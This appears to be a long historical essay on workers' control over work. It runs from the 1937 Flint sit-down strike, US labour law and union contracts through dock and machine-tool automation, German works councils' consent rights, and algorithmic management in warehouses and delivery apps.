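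The number of men inside Fisher One ranged from 90 to more than 1,000, and inside Fisher Two from 17 to about 450. Strikes spread to more than a dozen other GM plants, and parts shortages closed many more, until 136,000 people were out of work. GM had planned to make 224,000 cars in January but made 60,000, and it made 151 in the first ten days of February.

On 11 January GM turned off the heat at Fisher Two and its guards stopped a food delivery. When the strikers took over the gate, police attacked with tear gas and then guns, wounding thirteen people, but failed to get in. Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, sent in the National Guard to keep the peace. Murphy had won election with strong union support, and the UAW had timed its plans around his taking office on 1 January.

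GM also went to court. The first judge ordered the strikers out, but he turned out to own nearly $220,000 of GM shares, and his order had no effect. On 1 February the strikers staged a fight at one Chevrolet plant to draw the guards away, and captured another, Chevrolet Four, which made all of Chevrolet's engines. The next day a second judge ordered the strikers out of the Fisher plants and threatened the union with a $15 million fine. Murphy disapproved of the occupation but refused to have the Guard enforce the order, saying, "I'm not going down in history as 'Bloody Murphy'!"

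The strike ended on 11 February with a rather modest agreement, which Virginia Tech's *Which Side Are You On?* reproduces. GM recognised the UAW as the bargaining agent for the union's members only, promised not to punish anyone for joining the union or striking, and agreed to start negotiations within a week. The union agreed to leave the plants and not to interrupt production during negotiations. GM made its main concession in a separate letter to Murphy, quoted in Time's *Peace & Automobiles*, promising not to bargain with any other group at the struck plants for six months. American Heritage counts 17 such plants, and Press Association's *Terms of Settlement*, a report from the time, counts 20.

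Eight months later the UAW had nearly 400,000 paying members. Chrysler recognised it in April 1937, after another sit-down, and Ford in 1941.

A few dozen people at the right point could hold up a company of this size, but only with help. Strikers elsewhere closed other plants, volunteers cooked for the men inside, and Murphy declined to remove them. GM's attempt to move the dies shows that an employer can respond to a bottleneck by making sure no single plant is indispensable.

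### What the law allowed and forbade

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 recognised workers' right to organise, but employers evaded it easily, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. Congress passed the Wagner Act the same year, giving workers a legal right to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Employers could no longer fire people for union activity, set up unions under their own control, or refuse to bargain with a union that most workers had chosen. A new National Labor Relations Board held union elections and heard complaints. The Act placed no prohibitions on unions. It did not cover farm workers, domestic servants or government employees, and it required employers to bargain but not to agree to anything.

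The car companies ignored the Act because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down too. The Flint strikers therefore won recognition by force while their legal right to it was still in doubt. In April 1937 the Court upheld the Act, reasoning that a stoppage at a large steel company would disrupt trade between the states. The Flint strike had just shown such disruption by cutting GM's output that winter.

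The sit-down strike lost public sympathy once workers had a lawful way to win recognition. Smithsonian magazine reports that almost half a million Americans had taken part in one by the end of 1937, and that the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers could fire workers for doing so. The Court had already said in 1938 that employers could permanently replace workers who walked out over pay or conditions. Together these rulings weakened semi-skilled workers considerably, because the law still protected walkouts but no longer protected sit-downs, and these workers were easier to replace during a walkout.

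The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage, at first 25 cents an hour, required extra pay for long weeks, and banned most child labour in industries that traded across state lines. It covered workers whether or not they had a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1975) describes its rules on hours as a minimum from which unions negotiated better terms. The Act did not limit how fast employers could run the line.

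In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act over President Truman's veto. Workers kept the right to organise and gained a right to refuse to take part. Most of the new prohibitions fell on unions:

- They could no longer make employers hire only union members, and states could ban contracts that required workers to join after they were hired.
- They could not get workers at one company to stop handling another company's goods. This prevented unions from using bottlenecks between companies, although a supplier's own employees could still strike over their own terms.
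- They could be sued for breaking a contract.
- A president could ask a court to suspend, for up to 80 days, a strike that threatened national health or safety.

The Taft-Hartley Act also took the Wagner Act's protection away from foremen. Many had formed a union of their own during the war, and earlier in 1947 the Supreme Court had ruled that employers must bargain with it. Now an employer could fire a foreman for joining. Employers depended on foremen to carry out their orders, and the new law made it much riskier for foremen to refuse as a group.

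### How far unions grew, and what they did to pay

According to White, over 30 per cent of workers outside farming belonged to unions in the 1940s and 1950s. The share is now under 10 per cent, and around 6 per cent in private companies. Membership kept rising until the late 1970s, when it reached 21 million, and is now about 14 million. Strikes have fallen further. About 4 million workers went on strike in 1970, compared with 539,000 in 2023, which journalists called the "Year of the Strike".

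The rise is harder to date than the fall, because unions exaggerated their membership. According to American Heritage, membership grew by 156 per cent between 1936 and 1941. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) instead uses opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, which had asked people since 1937 whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. The share of households with a member moved between 11 and 15 per cent from 1937 to 1940, with no clear growth, then roughly doubled during the war. The polls probably miss some members, such as laid-off workers who had stopped paying dues. But the CIO, the federation of the new industrial unions, privately concluded in 1942 that its official membership figure was twice the true one.

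If the polls are right, the Flint strike and the Wagner Act made it possible for unions to grow, but most of the new members joined when the government needed weapons. *The Chrysler-UAW Umpire System* recounts that union leaders agreed in December 1941 not to strike for the rest of the war. The government, for its part, let unions automatically enrol new workers at defence contractors and take dues from their pay.

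Farber and colleagues also studied whether unions made incomes more equal, using more than 500 surveys with about 980,000 responses. They weighted the responses to match the census because Gallup had interviewed too few Southerners, Black people and poor people. Union households earned 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union ones. The advantage was larger for people with less schooling, who were also the most likely to be union members in the 1950s and 1960s.

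To measure the overall effect of unions, they estimated what incomes would have been without them. They gave more weight to non-union households that resembled union households in age, race, schooling and state, so that the non-union group matched the whole population. They then compared this group's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one household has everything, with the actual one. The actual coefficient fell by 0.053 between 1936 and 1968. Without unions it would have fallen by 0.040, so unions account for about 24 per cent of the drop. By the same method, the decline of unions accounts for about 10 per cent of the rise in inequality from 1968 to 2014.

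This method assumes that unions changed only their members' pay and that the two kinds of household had no hidden differences. Comparing states over time gives a lower figure of 14 to 17 per cent for the earlier period. National trends give 35 per cent, which is best treated as an upper limit.

Something else could still have strengthened unions and reduced inequality at the same time. So Farber and colleagues looked at two national policies that affected some states much more than others, the Wagner Act and wartime defence contracts. States where these policies brought in more union members saw larger falls in the share of income going to the richest tenth. The same states did not stand out in later periods, and defence spending during the Korean War, when the government was not promoting unions, had no such effect. The estimate for the Wagner Act alone is too imprecise to exclude zero,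 and Farber and colleagues advise against applying these estimates to other periods. Still, four methods with different weaknesses support the same conclusion, and unions probably caused a substantial part of the fall in inequality.

### What the contracts controlled

Higher pay did not necessarily mean more control over the work. In the first years after Flint, GM's workers tried to get both by stopping work whenever they had a grievance. Alexander's *Impartial Umpireships* cites counts of 170 stoppages between February and June 1937 and 300 in 1938. Many were wildcat strikes, which the union's leaders had not authorised. Both GM and Walter Reuther, who ran the union's GM department, wanted them to end. Reuther told union delegates in June 1940 that one worker's two-month layoff was no reason to stop 90,000 others from working.

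That month GM and the UAW agreed on a system for settling grievances, which Alexander later helped to run. A worker's elected union representative, the committeeman, first took the complaint to the foreman. If that failed, the union's shop committee took it to the plant's managers, and then a board of two people from each side considered it. If the complaint was still unsettled, an outside umpire, whom both sides paid, made the final decision. In return, the union gave up strikes over anything the umpire could decide.

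Discipline made up the largest group of the umpire's cases. At first he could decide only whether a worker was guilty, not change the penalty. From 1941 he could reduce the penalty in most cases, and the umpires came to expect GM to try increasingly long suspensions before firing someone. Seniority disputes were the second-largest group. In the early 1930s, men with ten or twenty years at a car company had found that their service gave them no protection from layoffs. Under the union contracts, length of service largely determined who was laid off and who was recalled first, so a foreman could no longer save his favourites' jobs.

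These large limits on managerial control protected even workers who were easy to replace, but they depended on union officials, who decided which complaints went forward. Of about 10,800 cases that regional officials appealed to the umpire between 1950 and 1958, the union dropped some 55 per cent before a hearing was scheduled. The two sides disposed of another 41 per cent, and the umpire decided 4 per cent. Alexander admired this screening, and it must have removed many hopeless cases. A member whose complaint the union dropped could appeal only within the union.

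GM did not let the umpire rule on the speed of work. It had announced in 1935 that it would not let an outsider decide anything where a compromise might hurt the business in the long run. According to Alexander's reconstruction of the 1940 talks from interviews and press reports, GM drafted the umpire's powers and refused when the union tried to widen them. But since the umpire could not rule on production standards, the union kept the right to strike over them during the contract, provided it negotiated first and its leaders approved. This left workers with a lawful way to use their position on the line. Ford's workers used theirs in May 1949, when they struck for more than three weeks over the speed of the line at the River Rouge plant.

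Most disputes over speed never got that far, and turned on time study. Krupansky (1983), in *General Motors Corp., Inc., Petitioner, v. National Labor Relations Board, Respondent*, a federal appeals court ruling, sets out GM's method. As well as timing the job, the observer noted every delay, then decided which delays to allow for and which to ignore as unlikely to happen again. The standard for an eight-hour shift was

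units per shift = (480 minutes − allowed delays) ÷ minutes per unit

Suppose a part takes 45 seconds to make and the observer allows 30 minutes for delays in an eight-hour shift. The standard is then 600 parts per shift. If he decides that half of those delays were one-off events and stops allowing for them, the standard rises to 620, even though nobody has found a faster way to do the job.

Under the 1940 contract, a worker who challenged a standard was entitled to "all of the facts of the case". Some unions trained time-study stewards, members who learned the method so that they could check the company's figures. In 1947 an umpire ruled that GM must show the union the time for each element but need not hand over the observer's original sheets, which were the only place where the ignored delays appeared. The union did not win a court ruling on the sheets until 1983. In that dispute, GM had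 agreed to cut one standard from 8,960 pieces a shift to 7,800, then raised it to 9,100 two months later. It had given the union a list of the delays it said it had removed, but not their times. The appeals court agreed with the Labor Board that the union needed the original sheets. Swedish metalworkers had won full information on time studies in 1945.

The broadest limit on the union was the management rights clause, which reserves decisions on production and technology to the employer. The arbitration decision *Phase I Opinion Award* (Eischen, 2023) quotes GM's version, which makes the company "solely and exclusively" responsible for its products, plant locations, production schedules and "methods, processes and means of manufacturing". In 1987 the union won a promise restricting plant closures during the life of a contract, but the promise had to be made in a side letter, and the clause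 remained.

The contracts limited discipline more than the other two parts of managerial control, evaluation and direction. Workers gained some influence over evaluation because they could challenge the standards, but the company kept almost all control over direction.

### The strike of 1945–46 and the agreement of 1950

The UAW tried to get a say in company decisions. In December 1940 Reuther proposed using spare capacity in the car plants to build military aircraft, under a board that included union representatives. The government converted the plants after Pearl Harbor, and *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (1942) describes the union claiming credit for its foresight, but the companies stayed in control.

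In November 1945, about 320,000 GM workers went on strike. Reuther demanded a 30 per cent rise with no increase in the price of cars, and told GM to open its books if it claimed it couldn't afford this. GM was willing to discuss wages but regarded prices and profits as none of the union's business. After 113 days the strikers settled for a rise of 18.5 cents an hour, about 17 per cent. GM made no commitment on prices and did not open its books.

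The union did not make that demand the centre of a strike again. In 1950 it signed a five-year contract with GM that provided pensions, part of the cost of health insurance, annual pay rises, and further rises to match the cost of living. *Fortune* magazine called the contract the Treaty of Detroit and judged that the billion dollars GM had paid for peace was a bargain, because the company could now plan production years ahead. Other large manufacturers soon signed similar contracts.

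### Was it the most that workers could get?

White thinks the 1950 agreement followed from the design of New Deal law. In White's account, the reformers behind the Wagner Act wanted orderly unions that would raise wages and keep production steady. The law protected unions that accepted this role, but not the sit-downs, slowdowns and sudden stoppages workers had used to contest control of the job. Union leaders then helped suppress these tactics. On this view, Taft-Hartley mostly put into statute what courts and union leaders had already established.

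The events at GM fit this account fairly well. The union had promised in its first agreement not to interrupt production, and by 1939 its GM department was telling members that it would "not tolerate" unauthorised strikes. But White's argument works less well for the assembly line than for the skilled trades. The men at Flint had never controlled production as Midvale's machinists had, so the New Deal could not have taken that control from them. They lost a newer and more limited power to stop the line at once, without permission, when it ran too fast.

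The opposing view is that the bargain was the most the unions could have won, and GM's conduct is good evidence for it. GM recognised the union in 1937, when the company's output had fallen almost to nothing, but it refused to widen the umpire's powers in 1940 and sat through a 113-day strike rather than discuss its prices. Politics was also turning against unions, and by 1947 both houses of Congress had the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto of Taft-Hartley. White largely accepts this view, conceding that workers who return to the older kind of defiance will probably be persecuted and "will not win very much".

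The UAW probably could not have won a share in GM's business decisions by striking in 1946. But its leaders may not have had to police wildcat strikes as firmly as they did, and Congress might have been able to give workers a legal say in such decisions when unions were at their strongest.

White also claims that giving up control eventually destroyed the unions, but this is harder to accept as a main cause of their decline. Density stayed high through the 1950s, and membership kept growing for more than 25 years after the 1950 agreement. The other causes White lists, which include foreign competition, automation and employers' renewed hostility, fit the timing at least as well. Taft-Hartley isn't an obvious cause either. Farber and colleagues found no reliable effect on density from the state laws against compulsory membership that it permitted.

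The bargain left the unions badly placed to deal with automation. They could strike over the speed of a job, but the management rights clause let GM decide whether a person or a machine did it.

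## Automation and legal rights of co-decision, 1950–2000

Unlike the car workers, dockworkers on the American West Coast had a say in whether a machine could do their jobs. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, enforced rules that left employers little reason to buy labour-saving equipment. Eight men usually worked each hatch of a ship, with four resting while the other four handled cargo. For many goods, a sling could hold no more than 2,100 pounds. Dockworkers also had to move cargo from the pallet it arrived on to another pallet before it could go aboard.

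### The dockers sell their rules

By the late 1950s the union's president, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues had concluded that they could not hold off machines indefinitely with guerrilla tactics, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. They decided to give up the rules in exchange for money while employers were still willing to pay.

The Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the shipping employers, agreed in its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), $11 million of this was reserved to guarantee wages. If new machinery or methods cut the men's average below 35 hours a week, the fund made up the difference,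 but it paid nothing if the cause was a decline in trade. Most of the rest was for retirement, disability and death benefits. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 at 65, about 2,800 hours' basic pay, or could retire from 62 and take the money in monthly payments. Employers also promised not to lay men off because of automation.

In return, employers could bring in new machines, build heavier loads and hire only the men they needed. The minimum crew in the hold fell to four men, with more for cargo moved by hand. When employers introduced a new method, they had to discuss the crew size with the union, but if the talks failed they could impose their own figure and argue about it afterwards. Men had to keep working as ordered during a dispute unless it concerned a genuine danger to health or safety. If they stopped work in breach of the agreement, the fund could lose up to $13,650 a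 day.

The union kept its ban on speed-up, which the agreement defined as an onerous load on an individual worker. Higher output from machines or smaller gangs did not count as speed-up. The dockers therefore kept a limit on how hard each man had to work, which Ford's workers had never had, but sold their control over how many men would do the work.

The agreement protected existing workers but did not preserve their jobs. Only men who were already fully registered could claim from the fund, so anyone who joined later would work under the new rules without a share of the payment for giving up the old ones. FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, which makes the fund roughly 15 per cent of the savings. Nobody in 1960 could be sure how much cargo would soon travel in containers, the standard steel boxes that cranes lift on and off ships,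 so it was hard to foresee how cheap the fund would look. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* puts the labour needed for one ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 after.

The number of workers covered by the union's contracts fell by 28 per cent, from about 18,000 in 1958 to 17,000 in 1962, 15,000 in 1971 and 13,000 in 1973. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote a history of the agreement in 1979 and found that membership had shrunk without layoffs and that earnings had risen, according to Air Freight News (2023).

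The remaining dockers could still close the ports, and in 1971–72 they did so for 134 days, in the longest dock strike the country had seen. *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) traces the dispute to the loss of work to containers and to disagreement over who should pack and unpack them. The strikers won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for eligible fully registered men, and a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

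The dockers did not keep all of these gains. President Nixon had already used the Taft-Hartley Act to interrupt the strike, and a federal pay board then cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. A judge struck down the container tax in May 1972. The dockers could defend their pay on the waterfront, but the law stopped them from claiming the work that moved inland.

By 2000, West Coast ports handled nearly 45 per cent of the value of America's seaborne foreign trade and more than half of its containers, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *2000 Annual Report*. Shipping companies couldn't move the harbours elsewhere, as GM had tried to do with its stamping dies in Flint. The dockers' power had come to depend more on where they worked than on their numbers. A port that could run without dockers would end that power, which may be why automation was still holding up their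 contract talks in 2023.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Automation in machine shops affected what machinists were allowed to decide as well as how many of them a firm needed. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, describes two ways American engineers tried to automate lathes and milling machines after the Second World War.

With numerical control, a programmer in an office uses a drawing of the part to work out every movement the machine must make, and records these instructions as numbers on a tape. With record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the control system records the machine's movements, and the machine then repeats them. Noble compares numerical control to a loom that follows punched cards, and record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance.

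Engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback in 1947, which could repeat a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was soon developing numerical control for the Air Force. GE stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control.

Noble argues that managers chose numerical control largely because it took control away from the shop floor. His best evidence is testimony from the people involved. Earl Troup of GE recalled that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, the number of cuts and output. Numerical control gave that power to managers, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" John Dutcher, a GE engineer, remembered Bethlehem Steel asking for an automatic grinding machine because its operators decided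 among themselves how many steel rolls to finish in a day. Workers at Bethlehem were apparently still restricting output about half a century after Taylor left.

Numerical control came close to what Taylor had wanted from the planning office, because the instructions went directly to the machine on tape instead of on a card to a machinist, who could ignore them or work slowly.

### Did managers choose it for control?

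Noble's own account gives several other reasons why record-playback failed. The system copied any error in the pattern it traced, and its motors added more errors during both recording and playback. Its roughly 200 electronic tubes seemed too complicated for a factory floor. The engineers ran out of money before they had dealt with the complaints. GE offered the system only to machine-tool builders, who had existing designs to protect, and not to the small workshops that might have wanted it. The most powerful customer, the Air Force, was becoming interested in shapes too complex for a machinist to cut by hand.

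Record-playback did not favor machinists either. Its designers promoted it as a way to get more out of a few excellent machinists and leave the repeat runs to lower-paid operators. Noble acknowledges that robot makers used the same recording method for years. Employers who bought those robots evidently did not object to recording a worker's skill in itself.

B. Kuttner, the president of a computer tooling firm, raised an economic objection in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Numerical control suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, which were too small to justify a special machine and too large to make economically by hand. Kuttner thought that about 90 per cent of the machines were in small job shops, where an experienced machinist still controlled the process and planned how to cut the metal. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 trade survey in which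 60 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in plants with more than a hundred employees. But these plants also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by then a machine tool in a large plant was no more likely to be numerically controlled than one in a small plant.

In 1968 Erik Christenson, a technical consultant with the Trades Union Congress, examined automatic machines in use in Britain. He found that machinists kept control only where they did the programming, either by recording the movements themselves, as on six jig borers (machines for drilling very accurate holes), or by setting up the program by hand, for example with a plugboard. They also stayed on the same pay scale as men on conventional machines. Christenson doubted that this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions to the planning department. His evidence is about control and pay, and six jig borers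 are too few to show whether the arrangement was efficient.

American machinists might have had something similar. Rough Type's *The politics of programming* describes Specialmatic, a control system sold by a small New York company. Its keys and dials let a skilled machinist write the program at the machine.

Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. Noble is probably right about what many managers wanted, but he is less convincing on how much their wishes decided the outcome, because the Air Force's money and requirements would have favoured numerical control even if every manager had trusted his machinists.

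The British case suggests that bargaining mattered as well as design. Programming by hand resembled the machinists' old work closely enough for their unions to claim it. American managers treated numerical programming as a new function outside the union's jurisdiction, and the management rights clause gave a union little basis for objecting, while US law gave it little help. Rogers (2020), in *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change*, finds that employers can typically install new technology whatever their workers prefer. Rogers also cites evidence that American employers use technology to gain power over workers more often than employers do in countries with stronger protections.

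### Information and negotiation in Norway and Sweden

Some European unions tried to get involved before employers chose new machines. In the early 1970s the Norwegian metalworkers' union worked with researchers at the Norwegian Computing Centre, including the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, to study computer systems from the workers' point of view. In 1975 the national union federation and the employers' federation signed a general agreement on such systems. Employers had to inform workers' representatives about systems that would affect them, in language non-specialists could understand, and workers could elect data stewards to deal with these systems.

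Data stewards had much the same purpose as the time-study stewards in American car plants, but they could get involved while a system was being planned. Norwegian employers still made the final decision.

Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976 made negotiation a legal duty, partly in response to the 1906 bargain over the employer's right to manage. An employer with a union contract must start negotiations before deciding on any important change to the business or to union members' work. If local talks fail, the union can take the matter to national talks. The employer must normally wait until these finish, but may then go ahead with its plan. The union can veto a decision only in narrow cases, such as when the use of contractors is likely to break the law or the union contract.

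The Act therefore gives workers time and information but usually no power to refuse. A strong union can do a lot with early warning, but a weak one may be unable to change the outcome.

### The German right of consent

Germany went further on a limited list of subjects. Under its Works Constitution Act of 1972, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees. Section 87(1) no. 6 requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing or using "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). The same section covers piece and bonus rates, so a German works council has a say in the kind of standards that Bedaux's engineers had set for British workers.

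The courts have read the rule broadly. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that the rule covers any device that can be used for monitoring, even if the employer bought it for something else. An article from another law firm, Ius Laboris, says that 80 per cent of computer applications can reveal their users' behaviour or performance. Unlike the American stopwatch ban, the German rule depends on what a device can do, so it has remained useful as technology has changed.

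If the works council refuses, the employer can't go ahead alone. Either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, to which each appoints the same number of members. The two sides choose an independent chair, or the labour court appoints one if they can't agree. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and the committee has discussed the matter again. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement and binds both sides. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

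The employer pays for all this, including the chair's fee. The council is not allowed to organise a strike, but a union can still strike over its own contract.

A chair whom neither side controls can approve a device over the council's objections, so the council's right is not a true veto, though it is often called one. It is still much stronger than a right to consultation, because a German employer must settle the dispute before using the device, whereas the West Coast employers could impose a crew size and argue about it later. Delay is expensive, so the employer has a reason to offer concessions, such as limits on who may see the data.

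The rule applies even when the employer has a good reason. Mondaq's *Spying on employees in the workplace* describes a company that wanted cameras to find out who was stealing mail and had to go to its works council first. IOE's *Germany labour court decision on video surveillance for distance monitoring* describes a company that used images of its staff during the Covid-19 pandemic to check that they were keeping their distance. The court found that the company had violated the works council's rights.

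Co-decision depends on employees first electing a works council, and only about 40 per cent of German workers have one, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Lawyers at Luther, writing from the employer's side, complain that some councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. Austrian works councils have a similar right over controls that affect human dignity, but Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance* finds that councils and employees there often don't fully use the law because they lack expertise. German law now treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess artificial intelligence.

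The most important limit on the right of co-decision is the range of subjects it covers. A machine that replaces a worker without monitoring anyone falls under section 90, which requires the employer only to inform and consult the council. If a major change eliminates many jobs, the council can also demand compensation for the people affected, and a conciliation committee can impose it. But the council can't stop the employer from buying the machine. This is rather like the dockworkers' agreement, in which the workers got money and the employer decided what work remained.

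| Right | German example | If workers' representatives object |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A third of the supervisory board in firms with 500 to 2,000 employees | The shareholders' representatives can outvote them |
| Consultation | New machinery and working methods | The employer can go ahead after discussing it |
| Consent | Devices that can monitor staff | The employer must wait for an agreement or a committee's decision |

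### What these rights changed

The best evidence is on board seats, because a change in the law created something close to an experiment. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers' representatives a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. A reform ended this requirement for companies with fewer than 500 employees that were incorporated after 10 August 1994, but older companies still had to comply. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies founded shortly before and after the reform. As a check, it made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

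They found no detectable effect on wages. Their estimates were close to zero and ruled out a gain of more than about 4 per cent, well below the advantage that American union households had. Workers' share of revenue did not change either.

Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 per cent more capital in the long run, whereas critics had predicted that worker directors would push up wages at the expense of investment. The finding makes it unlikely that worker directors were generally holding machinery back, but it doesn't prove that those companies automated more, because capital includes buildings as well as machines.

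Results from elsewhere are similar. In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jäger and Schoefer, with Jarkko Harju, compared firms just above and below that size and found a small rise in wages and a larger one in productivity. Another study covered about ten reforms across 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on wage growth or labour's share of income, though its margins of error were wide.

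Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons why the effects are so small. Worker directors almost always hold a minority of seats. (German firms with more than 2,000 employees give them half, but shareholders have the deciding vote in a tie.) Many European employers already consult their staff informally. Unions and labour laws may also deal with most of the problems that a board seat could solve.

The first reason does not apply to a works council's right of consent, so these studies provide little evidence of what that right achieves. Wages are also a poor measure of its effects, because a council that stops an employer from recording every keystroke may not raise anyone's pay.

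Less is known about how works councils affect technology. The economists Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes used a 2016 survey of German workplaces to compare those with and without a council. Workplaces with a council generally had less digital technology, but where many employees did physically demanding work, a council was associated with more. This suggests that councils can distinguish between machines that help their members and machines that don't. This evidence is weaker than the board study's, because employees choose whether to elect a council, and workplaces with one may differ in other ways that affect which machines the employer buys.

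## Software that supervises, and the limits set on it, 2010–2026

Numerical control sent the planning office's instructions straight to the machine, but someone still had to supervise the operator. Since about 2010, employers have given a growing share of that supervision to software, a practice called algorithmic management. The software assigns, monitors or evaluates work, partly or fully in place of a manager. Much of it is ordinary scheduling and reporting software with no artificial intelligence.

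### From the scan to the dismissal

A worker in an Amazon warehouse scans each item she handles. The company needs the scans to track its stock, but they also show how many items she handles per hour and how long her scanner sits idle, which Amazon calls "time off task." Software compares her rate with a target. If she falls short, she can get a warning, and if she keeps falling short, she can lose her job.

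In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the federal labour board, in a letter about a worker the company had fired in Baltimore, that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". After The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon replied that no automatic system fired anyone and that supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts the case and argues that what matters is whether any supervisor did override it, and on what basis.

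Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had about 2,500 full-time workers and dismissed roughly 300 for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. Ford's dismissals in 1913 equalled 62 per cent of its average workforce, though that figure includes dismissals for any reason. Software doesn't necessarily make employers quicker to dismiss people, but at Amazon one system could direct workers, evaluate them and start the disciplinary process, a job that Taylor had divided among eight foremen.

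In June 2021, after years of criticism, Amazon said it would average time off task over a longer period. This presumably helps a worker who loses an hour to a jammed conveyor, but it does nothing for one who is steadily slower than the target.

### A score that decides who gets work

Ride-hailing and delivery apps such as Uber and Grab use software to match each order with a driver and monitor the driver during the job, according to *Algorithm as boss or coworker*, a study of delivery riders in Asia. The software can also discipline workers without dismissing them by giving them less work.

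Deliveroo riders in Italy booked their shifts in advance, and those with the best scores for reliability and for working at busy times chose first. A rider who missed a shift, or cancelled it too late, lost points whatever the reason. At the end of 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system discriminated against riders who were ill or on strike, because it treated them like anyone else who had failed to turn up. Deliveroo had already stopped using it. The following year, Italy's data protection authority fined Deliveroo and another delivery company, Foodinho, about €2.5 million each. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that the companies had scored riders and allocated work without being open enough about it or giving riders a proper chance to challenge the results.

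GM had to pay detectives to find union supporters and managers to fire them. Under Deliveroo's system, a rider who joined a strike lost her place in the queue for shifts even if nobody at the company knew or cared why she was absent. The software weakened strikes as a check on managerial control, possibly without anyone intending it to.

### Compared with the stopwatch

Taylor's two observers took two years to time the yard work at Bethlehem. Amazon gets its timings as a by-product of tracking its stock, so timing one more worker costs almost nothing. The equipment and software still cost money. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises an OECD survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries. Managers whose firms did not use such tools most often gave high cost as the reason.

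Software also times workers continuously. The workers at Separator could keep a steady pace while the time-study man was there and change it when he left. A warehouse worker who wants to hide how fast she can work has to hold back on every shift. Everyone else must do the same, including people on other shifts she never meets, because a single fast worker shows the employer what is possible. Somebody must still decide where to set the target and how much idle time to forgive. More data makes that decision better informed, but it cannot determine how hard people ought to work.

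Watertown's moulders knew who was timing them, but monitoring by software is often harder to notice. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) cites a survey of 18,429 working Americans in which 17 per cent of employees did not know whether their employer used technology to monitor their performance. In the OECD's survey, 27 per cent of managers whose firms used the tools said it was a problem that they could not follow the software's logic, and 28 per cent that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

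Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes that companies keep a public register of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers. Each entry would explain what the algorithm decides, what data it uses and where they come from, how much weight each item carries, and how much authority human reviewers have. By comparison, a moulder at Watertown needed only a watch to check Merrick's figure.

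Workers do not always prefer a human boss. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a retail warehouse, where researchers led some workers to believe that an algorithm had set their workload and others that a manager had. The first group was 17.9 per cent more productive on average, probably in part because they expected the algorithm to be fairer. Central planning had a similar appeal in Taylor's time. But the experiment tested the effect of workers' beliefs about who set their tasks, and it provides little evidence of how they would react to an algorithm that kept raising the target.

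### How far it has spread

Estimates of the use of algorithmic management range from about a fifth of workers to nine-tenths of firms. The main sources are the OECD's survey and two American surveys that Hertel-Fernandez discusses, one of them his own. For Europe, Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) reports research by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey.

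| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers in six countries | Their firm uses at least one of 15 tools: 90% in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan |
| Hertel-Fernandez, 2024 | 1,273 US workers | Some electronic monitoring: 69%. Schedules or tasks from software: 40% |
| American Job Quality Survey, 2025 | US employees | At least a little electronic monitoring of performance: 42% |
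| Eurofound | EU workers | Software monitors their performance: 19%. Allocates their tasks: 18%. Sets their hours: 10% |
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small and medium-sized EU firms | They use AI or algorithmic management: 42% |

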